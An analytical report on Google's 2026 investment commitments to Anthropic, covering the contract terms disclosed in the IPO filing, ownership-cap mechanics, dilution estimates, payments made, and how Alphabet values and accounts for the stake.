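The contracts became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock-market listing. Rijo counts 33 exhibits to the filing, five of them financing agreements with Google, Amazon's cloud business and Broadcom. Large parts of the commercial contracts are blacked out. US rules allow this for terms that a company treats as private or confidential, provided they are not material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic removed the revenue targets that trigger Google's funding, the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

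Google's deal has three main parts:

- Google bought about $10 billion of Series G-2 preferred shares.
- Google agreed to a financing facility, a promise to supply more money on request up to a fixed limit.
- Google got the right to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public.

Zinner, who worked from the October filing, gives the facility's limit as $20 billion, not the $30 billion in the headlines. Both figures are right, because Alphabet's accounts show that the contingent part of the commitment fell from $30 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of June. Google very probably put the other $10 billion into Anthropic's May round, since that amount plus $5 billion from Amazon equals that round's $15 billion of previously promised money.

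### Who can call for the money

According to Zinner, Anthropic can request funding through December 2030, subject to conditions under certain computing contracts with third parties and to targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Alphabet describes these conditions only as operational and financial milestones.

Zinner reports that Google can defer funding that depends on the revenue targets. This presumably means that Google can wait if Anthropic misses a target, though it could also mean a broader right to delay. Because the facility has an end date, a long enough delay would have the same effect as refusing to provide the money.

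In its accounts, Alphabet says the commitments include "rights to participate in future capital funding", which makes the arrangement sound more like an opportunity for Google. The two descriptions are compatible if Anthropic makes the request and Google receives an investment in return. But Google cannot invest the remaining money whenever it likes, except for what it could buy at the listing.

The revenue test looks back over a full year, which makes a big difference for a company growing this fast. In May, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent pace of sales projected over a year, passed $47 billion. Its actual revenue in the twelve months to the end of June was at most about $21 billion: $16.3 billion from the first half of 2026 and some part of the $4.6 billion it earned in 2025. A $30 billion target, for example, would therefore have been out of reach in June despite the higher run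 rate. Anthropic would have met that target by the end of September, since its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes coverage linked from the outlet's *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

The same delay would help Anthropic if its sales fell. Twelve-month revenue would still include the stronger months before the fall, so Anthropic might be able to draw money for some time after its business began to shrink. A test based on the latest month or quarter would have protected Google better.

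Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. This is mildly reassuring, but the agreement was only seven months old when Anthropic filed the prospectus, and the facility runs for more than four years after that. If the targets rise each year, exceeding the early ones is weak evidence that Anthropic will meet the later ones.

Less is known about the computing conditions. They may concern Anthropic's lease of equipment from Broadcom. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to finance up to $42 billion of the rent, under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, the same month as Google's agreement. If the conditions concern that lease, Google's funding would depend partly on Anthropic's dealings with a company that supplies it with Google-designed chips. This is a guess, though it would fit the larger package.

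### What Google gets for the later money

Google can pay the contingent money in several instalments, by buying shares or notes. The number of shares it gets depends on the conversion price, and it isn't clear how the contract sets that price. Amazon gained so much on its older notes because their prices were fixed long before the listing. Google wouldn't gain in this way if its price were set at the time of each payment.

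The evidence suggests that not all of the $40 billion was going in at a $350 billion valuation, though many readers of the April headlines would have assumed it was. If Google could demand shares at the February price, the $20 billion outstanding at the end of June would have bought stock worth about $46 billion at the May price. Alphabet would then have had a very valuable asset, but it recorded no asset for the commitment, only the $457 million liability. If the choice belongs to Anthropic instead, it would have little reason to ask for money at the February price when other investors were paying more than twice as much.

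Amazon's payments support the same conclusion. EconoTimes reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Series G stock and then, under its conditional commitment, another $5 billion in Series H, the May round. If Google's missing $10 billion also went into that round, it would have bought far fewer shares than the first $10 billion did.

The accounts make it very unlikely that Google still has a usable right to buy at February's price, but they don't establish how shares bought with the remaining money will be priced. The price could follow the stock market on the day Anthropic asks for the money, follow an average over some period, or include a discount.

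### The right to buy at the listing

The March agreement also let Google buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock in a private placement at the listing price. Each dollar it spent this way would reduce the facility by a dollar, so Google's maximum investment under the deal stayed at $40 billion.

Anthropic has to request money from the facility and meet the conditions, while Google could decide on its own to use the listing right. Anthropic would then get the money without having to meet a revenue target, but it would lose an equal amount of funding that it might have wanted later, perhaps when other investors were less willing to pay.

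EconoTimes found no sign in the 2 November filing that Google had used the right. On 17 November, Technopolis News reported that Google had used it to commit $10 billion to the placement, the full amount allowed. That leaves no more than $10 billion in the facility. Nvidia also committed $10 billion, and the other $6 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners.

Google paid the public offer price, so it got no discount on this part of the deal. The main benefit was a guaranteed chance to buy a large block of shares in an offering with strong demand. The shares Google bought for $10 billion gained about $1.7 billion in value on the first day of trading.

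### The 14.99% cap and the rollover note

The 2026 agreement limits Google's ownership of Anthropic to 14.99%. If Anthropic asks for money and the resulting shares would take Google over the limit, Google still has to provide the cash. It receives shares up to 14.99%, and the rest of the money stays in an interest-free loan called the rollover note.

The cap therefore limits how much of Google's money can become stock, but not how much Anthropic can receive. Anthropic can plan around the whole facility even if Google reaches the cap.

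At the listing, Google held about 1.77 billion of roughly 13.2 billion issued shares. If Anthropic issued new shares only to Google, it could sell about 245 million before Google reached the cap. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic then asked for the remaining $10 billion all at once, assuming that Google pays the market price and that the cap counts only issued shares.

| Share price | Money that becomes shares | Money left in the note | Google's stake afterwards |
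| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | $10 billion | None | 14.2% |
| $50 | $10 billion | None | 14.7% |
| $20 | About $5 billion | About $5 billion | 14.99% |

On these assumptions, the note would be used only if the share price fell below about $40, less than half the listing price. Anthropic would then be borrowing part of the money when selling shares was unattractive. Google would also be somewhat better protected than if all its money were in stock, because a company in trouble normally has to repay its lenders before its shareholders get anything. New shares for employees, or the conversion of Amazon's notes, would give Google more room and make the note even less likely to be used.

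Google's note is interest-free, while Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% a year on its notes, or 13% during a "breach period" under its contract. At 9%, a $5 billion note would cost Anthropic $450 million in interest in its first year. Google gives up that interest, presumably because it expects to convert the note into shares when it has room. How good a trade this is depends on whether the conversion price is fixed when Google lends the money or moves with the market afterwards.

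Amazon already holds notes that can't convert because of its own cap. Zinner reports that when these notes mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Google also owes Anthropic money because it resells Claude, so it might have a similar right, but it is unclear whether its rollover notes include one.

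Google can waive the cap, so it looks less like protection for Anthropic's independence than the old 15% limit did. A limit that Google is free to lift must serve Google's own purposes, such as staying below a threshold in accounting or competition law. However, Google might have been able to waive the old limit too, in which case the power to waive is not new.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) connects the caps with another gap in disclosure. Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal shareholders and related parties by their voting stock. Google and Amazon own non-voting stock, so two of Anthropic's largest financial relationships fall outside the sections where an investor would normally look for them. The exhibits therefore matter more than they would for most companies, even with the key numbers blacked out.

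### Amazon's deal of the same week

In the same week as Google's deal, Amazon and Anthropic announced that Amazon had agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. With the $8 billion from 2023 to 2025, this brought Amazon's total commitment to as much as $33 billion.

| | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement signed | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| First payment | $10 billion, Series G-2 shares | $5 billion, Series G-2 shares |
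| Conditional money | Up to $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Main conditions | Revenue targets and third-party computing contracts | Computing-capacity milestones |
| Blacked out | The revenue targets | The amounts of capacity |
| Time limit | December 2030 | 30 months after a liquidity event |
| Ownership cap | 14.99% | 12% |

Anthropic gets access to Amazon's remaining money in steps of $5 billion as it reaches capacity milestones in the two companies' commercial agreements. Google instead uses revenue targets, which are closer to a test of whether Anthropic can afford its bills from any supplier.

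Amazon's facility will probably close before Google's. According to Amazon's accounts, quoted in Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", a term that usually covers a stock-market listing. If the November 2026 listing counts, Anthropic has until May 2029 to use Amazon's money, about a year and a half less time than it has to use Google's.

Google's and Amazon's April commitments work in much the same way. Both companies bought the same preferred shares first and promised more money on conditions, and both may have to hold some of it as interest-free notes. In June 2026 Fortune called Google's stake less complex than Amazon's, which was split between preferred stock and convertible notes. That was a fair description of what the two companies held at the time, but it didn't reflect how similar their April commitments were.

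## How much did the April 2026 money change Google's percentage?

The $10 billion that Google paid immediately bought about 2.5% of Anthropic and raised Google's total stake by two or three percentage points, to about 14%. This only returned the stake to its early 2025 level, because sales of new stock to other investors had since cut it to 12% or less. These figures are estimates, as Google's percentage was not public between the court filings of early 2025 and the listing documents of late 2026. The only way to estimate the stake in April 2026 is to start with the earlier 14% and adjust for each funding round since.

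### From 14% to 12%

Anthropic raised money in three big rounds between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Allmind, the venture capital firm Lightspeed led the first and the investment firm ICONIQ led the second. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investment fund, announced that it had led the third with the investment firm Coatue.

If Google owned 14% just after the March 2025 round and bought nothing in the next two rounds, those rounds diluted its stake to 12.0%. If the 14% figure dates from before the March round, which is more likely, the stake fell to 11.3%. The table shows each step, with the spring 2026 purchases in the last row.

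| Event | New money | Valuation afterwards | Part of the company sold | Google's stake, if 14% was after the March 2025 round | Google's stake, if 14% was before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 round | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| September 2025 round | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| February 2026 round | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
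| Google's and Amazon's purchases, spring 2026 | $15 billion | $395 billion | 3.8% | 14.1% | 13.4% |

The February round was more than eight times the size of the one in March 2025, but it diluted existing holders only slightly more because Anthropic's valuation had risen about sixfold in eleven months. Its run-rate revenue had grown even faster, from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion.

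### Back to about 14%

Google and Amazon then bought $10 billion and $5 billion of new stock, which took Anthropic's value at February's share price from $380 billion to $395 billion. Google's existing shares shrank as a percentage, and its new ones came on top:

existing shares: 12.0% × 380 / 395 = 11.5%

new shares: 10 / 395 = 2.5%

Together they make about 14%, or 14.1% without intermediate rounding. Starting from 11.3%, the total is 13.4%. The order in which the two companies paid doesn't matter, because both bought at the same price.

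In both versions, Google's stake rose by 2.1 points rather than 2.5 because its own purchase diluted the shares it already had, and Amazon's purchase diluted them a little more.

Google would have needed to invest $9.8 billion to get back to exactly 14%. It paid $10 billion, so the companies may have chosen the sum to restore that stake, but $10 billion is also just a round number. Google would have paid less to stay at 14% by buying $1.8 billion of stock in the September round and $4.2 billion in the February round, because the share price nearly doubled between the two.

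### Why the answer is not 17%

It is tempting to take the 14% from the court filings, divide $10 billion by the $350 billion in the April headlines, and add the two:

14% + 10 / 350 = 16.9%

This figure is 2.8 points too high. Most of the error, 2.0 points, comes from using a percentage from early 2025 as if Anthropic had sold no stock since then. Another 0.3 points come from using February's pre-money valuation, and the remaining 0.5 from ignoring how the new shares dilute Google's old ones.

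A stake of 17% would also have broken the 14.99% ownership cap. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of preferred shares, so all of the money became stock. If Google had owned 14% just before the purchase, about $4.5 billion would have taken it to the cap, and the other $5.5 billion would have stayed in a rollover note instead.

The whole $10 billion fits under the cap only if Google owned no more than about 12.8% just before it bought. This supports the estimate of 12% or less without relying on the court filings, but it isn't conclusive, since Google can waive the cap and the contract may count shares differently.

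### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation covers only shares sold for cash in the rounds named above. Anthropic also issued stock in other ways, and Google may have received some of it.

The most obvious omission is employee stock. If Anthropic granted its staff new stock equal to 3% of the company between March 2025 and April 2026, beyond what earlier share counts had allowed for, Google's stake after April would be about a third of a percentage point lower. The amount Anthropic granted in those months is not known.

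Amazon's convertible notes could matter more. Amazon told Fortune that some of them had converted to preferred stock around the time of the February round. The estimate does not include the conversion's effect on Google's percentage, unless the 14% already counted the shares Amazon could claim.

The claims on future shares were large. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes reports that the company attributed $72.4 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs, agreements under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. These changes involved no cash payment, and the loss mostly reflects a rise in the value of the promised shares. The $72.4 billion was about 7.5% of Anthropic's May valuation.

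Google's own $750 million note, by contrast, would raise the estimate by 0.3 to 0.9 points if it had become shares by April at a price between those of March and September 2025. An older, lower conversion price would raise it more.

Google could also have bought stock in the 2025 and 2026 rounds, but it probably bought little, if any. Lichtenberg says Google invested roughly $23 billion before the listing. Two payments of $10 billion in 2026 make up most of that, and Google had already invested the remaining $3 billion or so by March 2025.

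Microsoft and Nvidia's investment adds a smaller uncertainty. In November 2025 they promised Anthropic up to $15 billion between them, and Allmind notes that the February round included only "a portion" of this. If Anthropic sold them another $5 billion of stock at about February's price before the end of April, Google's stake would be about 0.15 percentage points lower.

### Checking the estimate against the listing

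These omissions partly cancel out, but it is hard to tell by how much when working forward from 2025. The listing provides a rough check because it shows how many shares Google ended up with.

At $83 a share, the $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion potential shares. Without the stock that Anthropic sold at the listing, there were about 16.8 billion, so the investors who valued the company at $965 billion in May paid roughly $57 a share. February's price was then about $25. On those figures Google's three purchases of 2026 look like this:

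| Purchase | Approximate price | Approximate number of shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion, spring 2026 | $25 | 400 million |
| $10 billion, probably in the May 2026 round | $57 | 175 million |
| $10 billion, at the listing | $83 | 120 million |

That makes about 700 million of Google's 1.77 billion shares. The other 1.1 billion must come from Google's earlier investments, including the $750 million note if it had converted to shares.

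If we work back from these numbers, Google's stake rose in April 2026 from about 10.6% to about 13.7% of the shares in issue. This estimate relies on two assumptions, neither of which can be exactly right: that Anthropic issued no stock to employees between April and the listing, and that any notes that converted had done so by April.

The end point agrees well with the 13.4% to 14.1% from the first method, but the starting point is lower, so the increase is about three points instead of two. The increases differ because the valuations count all potential shares. Google's 400 million new shares were 2.5% of that larger total but about 3.7% of the shares actually issued. The first method adds a percentage of one total to a percentage that may well be of the other.

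Counting all potential shares, Google's stake rose from about 7% to 9.4%. At February's price, 9.4% of Anthropic was worth about $37 billion, while 14% would have been worth $55 billion.

### What would the other $30 billion buy?

The rest of the commitment doesn't buy a fixed percentage. The percentage depends on the share price at which Google's money converts into stock, and it is unclear how the contract sets that price. The table uses three prices that other investors are known to have paid. In each case, Google adds the full $30 billion to the money Anthropic had already raised at that price, and other investors supply everything else. The last two columns start from the 13.4% to 14.1% estimated for April and measure the cap on the same basis.

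| Share price | What $30 billion buys | Google's total if all of it became shares | Amount that fits under the 14.99% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 30 / 425 = 7.1% | 19.5% to 20.1% | $4 billion to $7 billion |
| May 2026 ($965 billion valuation) | 30 / 995 = 3.0% | 15.1% to 15.7% | $21 billion to $28 billion |
| Listing ($83 a share) | 30 / 1,530 = 2.0% | 13.3% to 13.8% | All $30 billion |

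The listing figure is 2.0% of all potential shares. Counting only issued shares, the same 361 million shares would be 2.7%.

Google very probably has no usable right to buy the later shares at February's price, which valued Anthropic at $350 billion. The first row applies that price to the whole $40 billion, which would add 11.4% to Google's old 14% and give it about a quarter of Anthropic. The row mainly shows how far off that reading of the April headlines was.

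The price at which Google invests affects its percentage more than the amount does. At the listing price, 7% of Anthropic would have cost Google about $114 billion, nearly four times the sum it promised.

The first $20 billion of this money fits the pattern. The $10 billion that Google very probably paid in May bought about 1% of the company. Anthropic was raising $65 billion, and a holder with 14% needed to buy $9.1 billion of it to keep the same percentage, so Google's percentage rose by only about a tenth of a point. Its $10 billion at the listing bought less than 0.7% of all potential shares, too little to keep its percentage from falling. Together, the two payments bought a smaller part of Anthropic than the earlier $10 billion from the spring had.

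The late rise in the offer price alone reduced Google's purchase by nearly 15 million shares. According to EconoTimes, Google's purchase agreement would have given it 135,135,135 shares at $74 each, the middle of the planned price range.

The same rise helped Amazon, because its old notes convert at fixed prices. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the rise from $74 to $83 added about $16.6 billion to the value of the shares Amazon could claim. If Google's later money had also come with a fixed price, the $30 billion would have mattered much more.

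### How much the cap holds back

The cap matters most when the share price is low. At February's price, Google could have turned at most a quarter of the $30 billion into stock, while at the listing price the cap would have had no effect. On these estimates, Google's percentage could not have risen much in any of the three cases, because either the shares were too expensive to add much or the cap stopped the purchase at 14.99%. Google would have needed a waiver to reach 20%.

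This conclusion depends on which shares the cap counts, and it may count more than issued ones. Amazon's cap is 12%, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing. Yet after the listing Amazon held 14.6% of the issued stock. Either its contract uses a larger total, such as all potential shares, or the contract exempts some of Amazon's shares. If Google's contract also counts all potential shares, Google's stake was about 9.4% after April, and about $26 billion of the $30 billion would have fitted under the cap even at February's price.

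The answer also depends on the price at which a rollover note would later convert into shares. Suppose Google had put in all $30 billion at February's price and the cap had forced about $25 billion of it into such a note. If the note converted at February's price, it would have been a claim on roughly a billion shares, worth more than $80 billion at the listing, and the cap would only have delayed Google's gain. If the note converted at the market price at the time, Google would have had a claim on only $25 billion of stock.

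*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms that only $10 billion of the facility remained after the listing. Investing that amount at the listing price would add less than one percentage point to Google's stake.

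## How much of the money has been paid, and what does Google own now?

By 20 November 2026, Google had paid Anthropic $30 billion of the $40 billion, in three equal parts. The last $10 billion is still conditional, and Anthropic can request it until December 2030. Google now owns 1.77 billion shares, about 13.3% of Anthropic's issued shares. The final prospectus gave 13.4%, but the underwriting banks then used their option to buy extra shares, which slightly diluted all shareholders. Google's stake is a little below the 14% reported in early 2025, but it would be about 8% without the three payments.

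### Whose money was in the May round?

Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026 raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion, including the new money. Anthropic said $15 billion of the $65 billion was money that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had already committed. Amazon supplied $5 billion of that, and Anthropic did not say who supplied the other $10 billion.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026), published the same day, reported that Google had contributed "several billion dollars" under a previously announced commitment. That could mean the $10 billion in cash from April or a first instalment of the contingent $30 billion. If the money was the April cash, Google had paid only $10 billion by the summer and might still have to pay $30 billion more.

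Google has almost certainly paid a first instalment of the conditional part of its commitment. In Alphabet's accounts, that part fell from $30 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of June. The April cash was a separate item and could not have caused the fall.

The cost of Alphabet's investments also suggests that Google made two payments of $10 billion. Alphabet reports a single figure for what it originally paid for most of its shareholdings in private companies, and this rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $28.4 billion to $47.6 billion. Two payments would explain the whole increase, while one would leave more than $9 billion unexplained. The increase is slightly under $20 billion probably because Alphabet's shares in the rocket company SpaceX became publicly tradable in those months, which removed their original cost from the figure. Alphabet invests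 in other private companies too, so the match is not proof, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The class of stock is also consistent with this, because Google's immediate investment had been in Series G-2 shares, not the Series H shares sold in May. Amazon's payments followed the same pattern.

The fall from $30 billion to $20 billion did not happen because Alphabet started separately counting the $10 billion of stock that Google had the right to buy at the listing. If Alphabet had already taken out that sum, Google's purchase in November would not have reduced the remaining $20 billion to $10 billion.

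It is less certain that Google's whole $10 billion went into Series H. "Several billion" is an odd way to describe $10 billion, and Microsoft, another large cloud company, may still have owed part of the investment it promised in 2025. If Microsoft supplied part of the unexplained $10 billion, Google must have put the rest of its instalment into something else, such as convertible notes. Alphabet's cost figure makes this unlikely. It covers only equity, so it would probably have risen by about $15 billion if Google had taken $5 billion in notes. Either way, Google had paid the money by the end of June.

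Google therefore paid about $20 billion in one quarter, roughly five or six times what it paid from 2023 to 2025. Its $10 billion may well have made it the largest investor in the May round, though Bloomberg's sources said only that each of the four lead firms put in more than $2 billion.

Anthropic announced the round 34 days after announcing Google's commitment, so by then it had met the conditions for the first instalment or Google had waived them. If those conditions included one of the secret revenue targets and Anthropic met it, the target must have been below about $21 billion, the most that Anthropic can have earned in the twelve months to the end of June.

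### The $26 billion private placement

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, $5 above the top of the range it had published the day before. Trading began on 19 November. The public offering and the private placement both closed on 20 November, so Google's newest shares date from that day.

In the placement, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 Class N shares to seven companies for about $26.0 billion. Google paid $10 billion for about 120 million of them, and Nvidia spent the same amount. Zinner reports that the chip company AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, so Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together paid roughly $2.5 billion.

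Anthropic had already been promised nearly half of the $26 billion. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips were delivered and put to use, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that sum. Google's $10 billion purchase also counts toward its April commitment. By Zinner's calculation, the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of promised financing into cash, so the placement raised $13.5 billion beyond those two agreements.

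Google seems to have received all the shares it paid for. EconoTimes reports that Google's purchase agreement, like the facility, allowed for a rollover note if Google reached its ownership limit. But the 313 million shares at $83 each account for the entire $26 billion, so very probably none of Google's money went into a note. Google also ended up with well below 14.99% of the issued stock.

### The ledger

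According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the facility, the conditional part of Google's funding, stood at $20 billion before Google's purchase at the listing and $10 billion after it. The $20 billion matches Alphabet's figure for the end of June, so Anthropic apparently took nothing more from the facility between July and the middle of November. The drop to $10 billion is consistent with the rule that each dollar spent at the listing reduced the facility by a dollar.

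| Part of the April 2026 commitment | Amount | Date | What Google received | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate cash | $10 billion | Spring 2026 | Series G-2 preferred shares | Paid |
| First instalment of the contingent $30 billion | $10 billion | By the end of June 2026 | Very probably Series H preferred shares | Paid |
| Purchase at the listing | $10 billion | 20 November 2026 | About 120 million Class N shares | Paid |
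| Rest of the facility | Up to $10 billion | By December 2030 | Nothing yet | Unpaid and conditional |

Three-quarters of the full commitment has been paid, including two-thirds of the contingent $30 billion. Only $10 billion of that contingent money was paid as the April headlines described, with Google required to pay after Anthropic met targets. Google chose to spend another $10 billion at the listing, with no revenue target attached.

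The $10 billion payments from May and November were part of the $40 billion announced in April, so adding all three figures to get $60 billion counts $20 billion twice. The $40 billion remains the most that Google can be required to invest under the deal.

Google paid between $3.3 billion and $4.15 billion from 2023 to 2025. Together with later payments, the total is between $33 billion and $34 billion. Lichtenberg's pre-listing figure of about $23 billion leaves about $3 billion for 2023 to 2025, which is closer to the lower estimate. This is weak evidence, because Lichtenberg may have started from the "more than $3 billion" in the 2025 court filings and added the new payments.

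Amazon has paid a smaller share of its April commitment. EconoTimes reports that $15 billion of Amazon's $20 billion facility was still available at the end of June. Amazon bought nothing in the placement, and its total investment was still about $18 billion at the listing. It had therefore paid $10 billion of a possible $25 billion, or 40%.

### From 13.7% to 13.3%

Many reports on the listing put Google's stake at 13.7%. That number comes from the preliminary prospectus of 17 November, which projected that after the listing Google would own 13.7% and Amazon 14.7%. The projection assumed that Google's $10 billion would buy 135,135,135 shares at $74 each, and that Anthropic would sell about 801 million new shares to the public.

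Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. Google got about 120 million shares at $83 a share, and Anthropic sold about 956 million to the public before the banks used their option to buy more. The final prospectus listed Google's stake as 13.4% and Amazon's as 14.6%.

Working backward from the final count of about 13.2 billion issued shares gives an estimate of each change's effect.

| | Google's shares | All issued shares | Google's stake |
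| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary plan at $74 | 1.785 billion | 13.08 billion | 13.6% |
| Same plan at $83 | 1.770 billion | 13.05 billion | 13.6% |
| With 155 million more shares sold to the public | 1.770 billion | 13.20 billion | 13.4% |
| With the banks' 147 million extra shares | 1.770 billion | 13.35 billion | 13.3% |

The first row shows 13.6% rather than 13.7% because the published share counts and percentages are rounded. Before rounding, Google's stake fell by a little over 0.2 percentage points between the two versions of the prospectus.

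The higher price reduced Google's stake by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the other six buyers in the placement also got fewer shares for their money, so there were fewer new shares in total. The larger public offering reduced Google's stake by about twice as much.

Amazon was not buying in the placement, so a higher price didn't reduce the number of shares it received, and its percentage fell by only about a tenth of a point.

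The final row of the table is the best estimate of what Google owns now. The prospectus left out the 147 million shares that the banks could still buy, and Anthropic announced on 20 November that they had bought all of them. This reduced Google's stake to about 13.3% and Amazon's to just under 14.5%. The latest figure for Google in Anthropic's prospectus is only slightly higher, at 13.4%, while the 13.7% figure was a forecast.

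These percentages count issued shares. Fully diluted, Google's stake is still just under 10%.

### Did the commitment raise Google's percentage?

Google's percentage rose clearly in the spring, when it and Amazon were the only known buyers and Google bought two-thirds of the new shares. In May it bought about 15% of the round, only slightly more than the percentage of the company it already owned. In November it bought 8.5% of the new shares, including those sold to the public, and its percentage fell.

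The next table shows Google's stake over the year. The last column shows what the stake would have been if Google had bought nothing under the deal and other investors had bought the same shares at the same prices. The figures for the spring and May use estimated share prices of about $25 and $57, and they don't account for any stock that Anthropic issued to employees during the year.

| Point in 2026 | Google's part of the new stock | Google's stake | Stake if Google had bought nothing |
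| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the April commitment | | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| After the spring purchases | 67% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| After the May round | 15% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| After the listing, with the banks' extra shares | 8.5% | 13.3% | 8.1% |

By this estimate, Google now owns about five percentage points more than it would have without the $30 billion. More than half of that increase came from the first $10 billion, which bought the cheapest shares.

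Google's rights under the deal did not let it buy enough shares in November to keep its stake at 13.8%. That would have cost about $16.3 billion, and Google had the right to buy only up to $10 billion at the listing. Google may not have wanted to spend more, since $16.3 billion would have used up most of the $20 billion left in its commitment.

Google's stake is almost three percentage points higher than in the weeks before the deal, but slightly below the 14% in the 2025 court filings. The rise looks smaller if measured from the 11.3% to 12.0% that the funding-round valuations suggest, though those figures may count potential shares differently. Google first regained the share it had lost since early 2025, then spent another $20 billion to keep its stake roughly the same.

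That large sum only kept Google's percentage roughly level because Anthropic was selling so much new stock. Between the start of April and 20 November, Anthropic sold nearly $200 billion of it: $15 billion in the spring, $65 billion in May and $117.6 billion at the listing. Google supplied about 15% of the total, which was close to its share of the company, so its percentage ended up close to where it had been in early 2025.

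### What could change the percentage next

The remaining $10 billion would not change Google's stake much. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner. At that price, $10 billion would buy about 112 million shares and raise Google's stake from 13.3% to 14.0%, if Anthropic issued no other stock.

Anthropic does not urgently need Google's last $10 billion. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the placement after fees, while $70.7 billion in contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. Its longer-term commitments are far larger. EconoTimes reports that the 2 November filing listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, of which $213.8 billion is subject to cancellation rights or depends on other agreements. Anthropic could well want the $10 billion before the facility ends in 2030, provided it can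 meet the conditions.

Converting all of Amazon's notes into shares could lower Google's percentage more than Google's last $10 billion would raise it. The conversion would create about 1.54 billion new shares, nearly fourteen times as many as Google would get for that $10 billion at the 20 November price. If both happened, Google would own about 12.5%.

Amazon's 12% cap prevents this for now, since Amazon already owns more than that. But Amazon could waive the cap, or sell some of its existing shares and convert notes to replace them. Either way, the new shares would dilute Google's stake.

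## What is the stake worth, and how does it appear in Alphabet's accounts?

Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $157 billion at the close of trading on 20 November 2026, nearly five times what Google had paid for them. More than half of that value comes from the small sums it invested before 2026. Alphabet has already counted much of the increase as profit, although there is no sign that it has sold any of the shares. In its accounts for June 2026, Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company".

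### From $8 billion to $157 billion

The table shows the holding's value at the price investors were paying on each date. The share numbers for April and May are estimates calculated backward from the listing.

| Date | Price | Google's shares | Value of the holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion for the whole company | 11.8% to 14% | $7.3 billion to $8.6 billion |
| April 2026 | About $25, from the February round | About 1.48 billion | $37 billion |
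| May 2026 | About $57 | About 1.65 billion | $94 billion |
| 18 November 2026, offer price | $83 | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 1.77 billion | $197 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97 | 1.77 billion | $172 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | 1.77 billion | $157 billion |

The April figure is probably too low. At the $800 billion valuation that investors were reportedly offering by then, Google's shares in Anthropic would have been worth about $75 billion.

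The value at the listing is the percentage multiplied by the number of issued shares and the price:

13.4% × 13.2 billion × $83 = $147 billion

With the outdated 13.7% forecast, the answer is $150 billion.

Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price moves the value of Google's holding by $1.77 billion. The holding lost $40 billion between the first trade and the close on the following day, which is more than Google has paid Anthropic since 2023. Zinner gives that closing price as $88.91, while MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives $88.30, a difference of $1.1 billion in the value of Google's holding.

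### Did Alphabet value the stake at $124 billion?

Alphabet's accounts for 30 June 2026 give a book value of $124.3 billion for nearly all its private shareholdings together. Alphabet says only that these "primarily consist of our investment in a private company". 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that this company was Anthropic. The report's headline uses the combined figure, rounded to $124 billion, as the value of Google's Anthropic shares.

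The stake was therefore worth at most $124 billion, and the same accounts suggest a lower maximum. Alphabet revalued $87.9 billion of its private holdings between April and June. It would have revalued its existing Anthropic shares because of Anthropic's May round, so those were worth at most $87.9 billion. Adding the $10 billion of stock that Google very probably bought in May gives a maximum of about $98 billion. The table's estimate of $94 billion is about $4 billion below that.

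*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) values the stake at $135 billion by applying the old 14% to the May valuation. That figure is very hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts, which listed all of its private holdings together at less than that.

Lichtenberg wrote in November that Alphabet had reported a $117 billion unrealized gain on its "private stake". This can't be the gain on Anthropic alone, because at the end of June Google's Anthropic shares were worth only about $70 billion more than it had paid for them. All of Alphabet's private holdings together gained $113.6 billion in the first half of 2026, including gains on SpaceX from before its June listing.

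### Three sets of accounting rules

While Anthropic was private, Alphabet recorded the shares at what it had paid and changed that figure only when it had evidence of a new price, usually a sale of the same or similar stock, such as a funding round. Alphabet also has to write an investment down if it judges that its value is impaired. Between rounds the recorded value stayed the same, however well or badly Anthropic was doing, and then jumped when a new round set a higher price. The shares Google bought for $10 billion in the spring were probably on its books at about $23 billion by the end of June.

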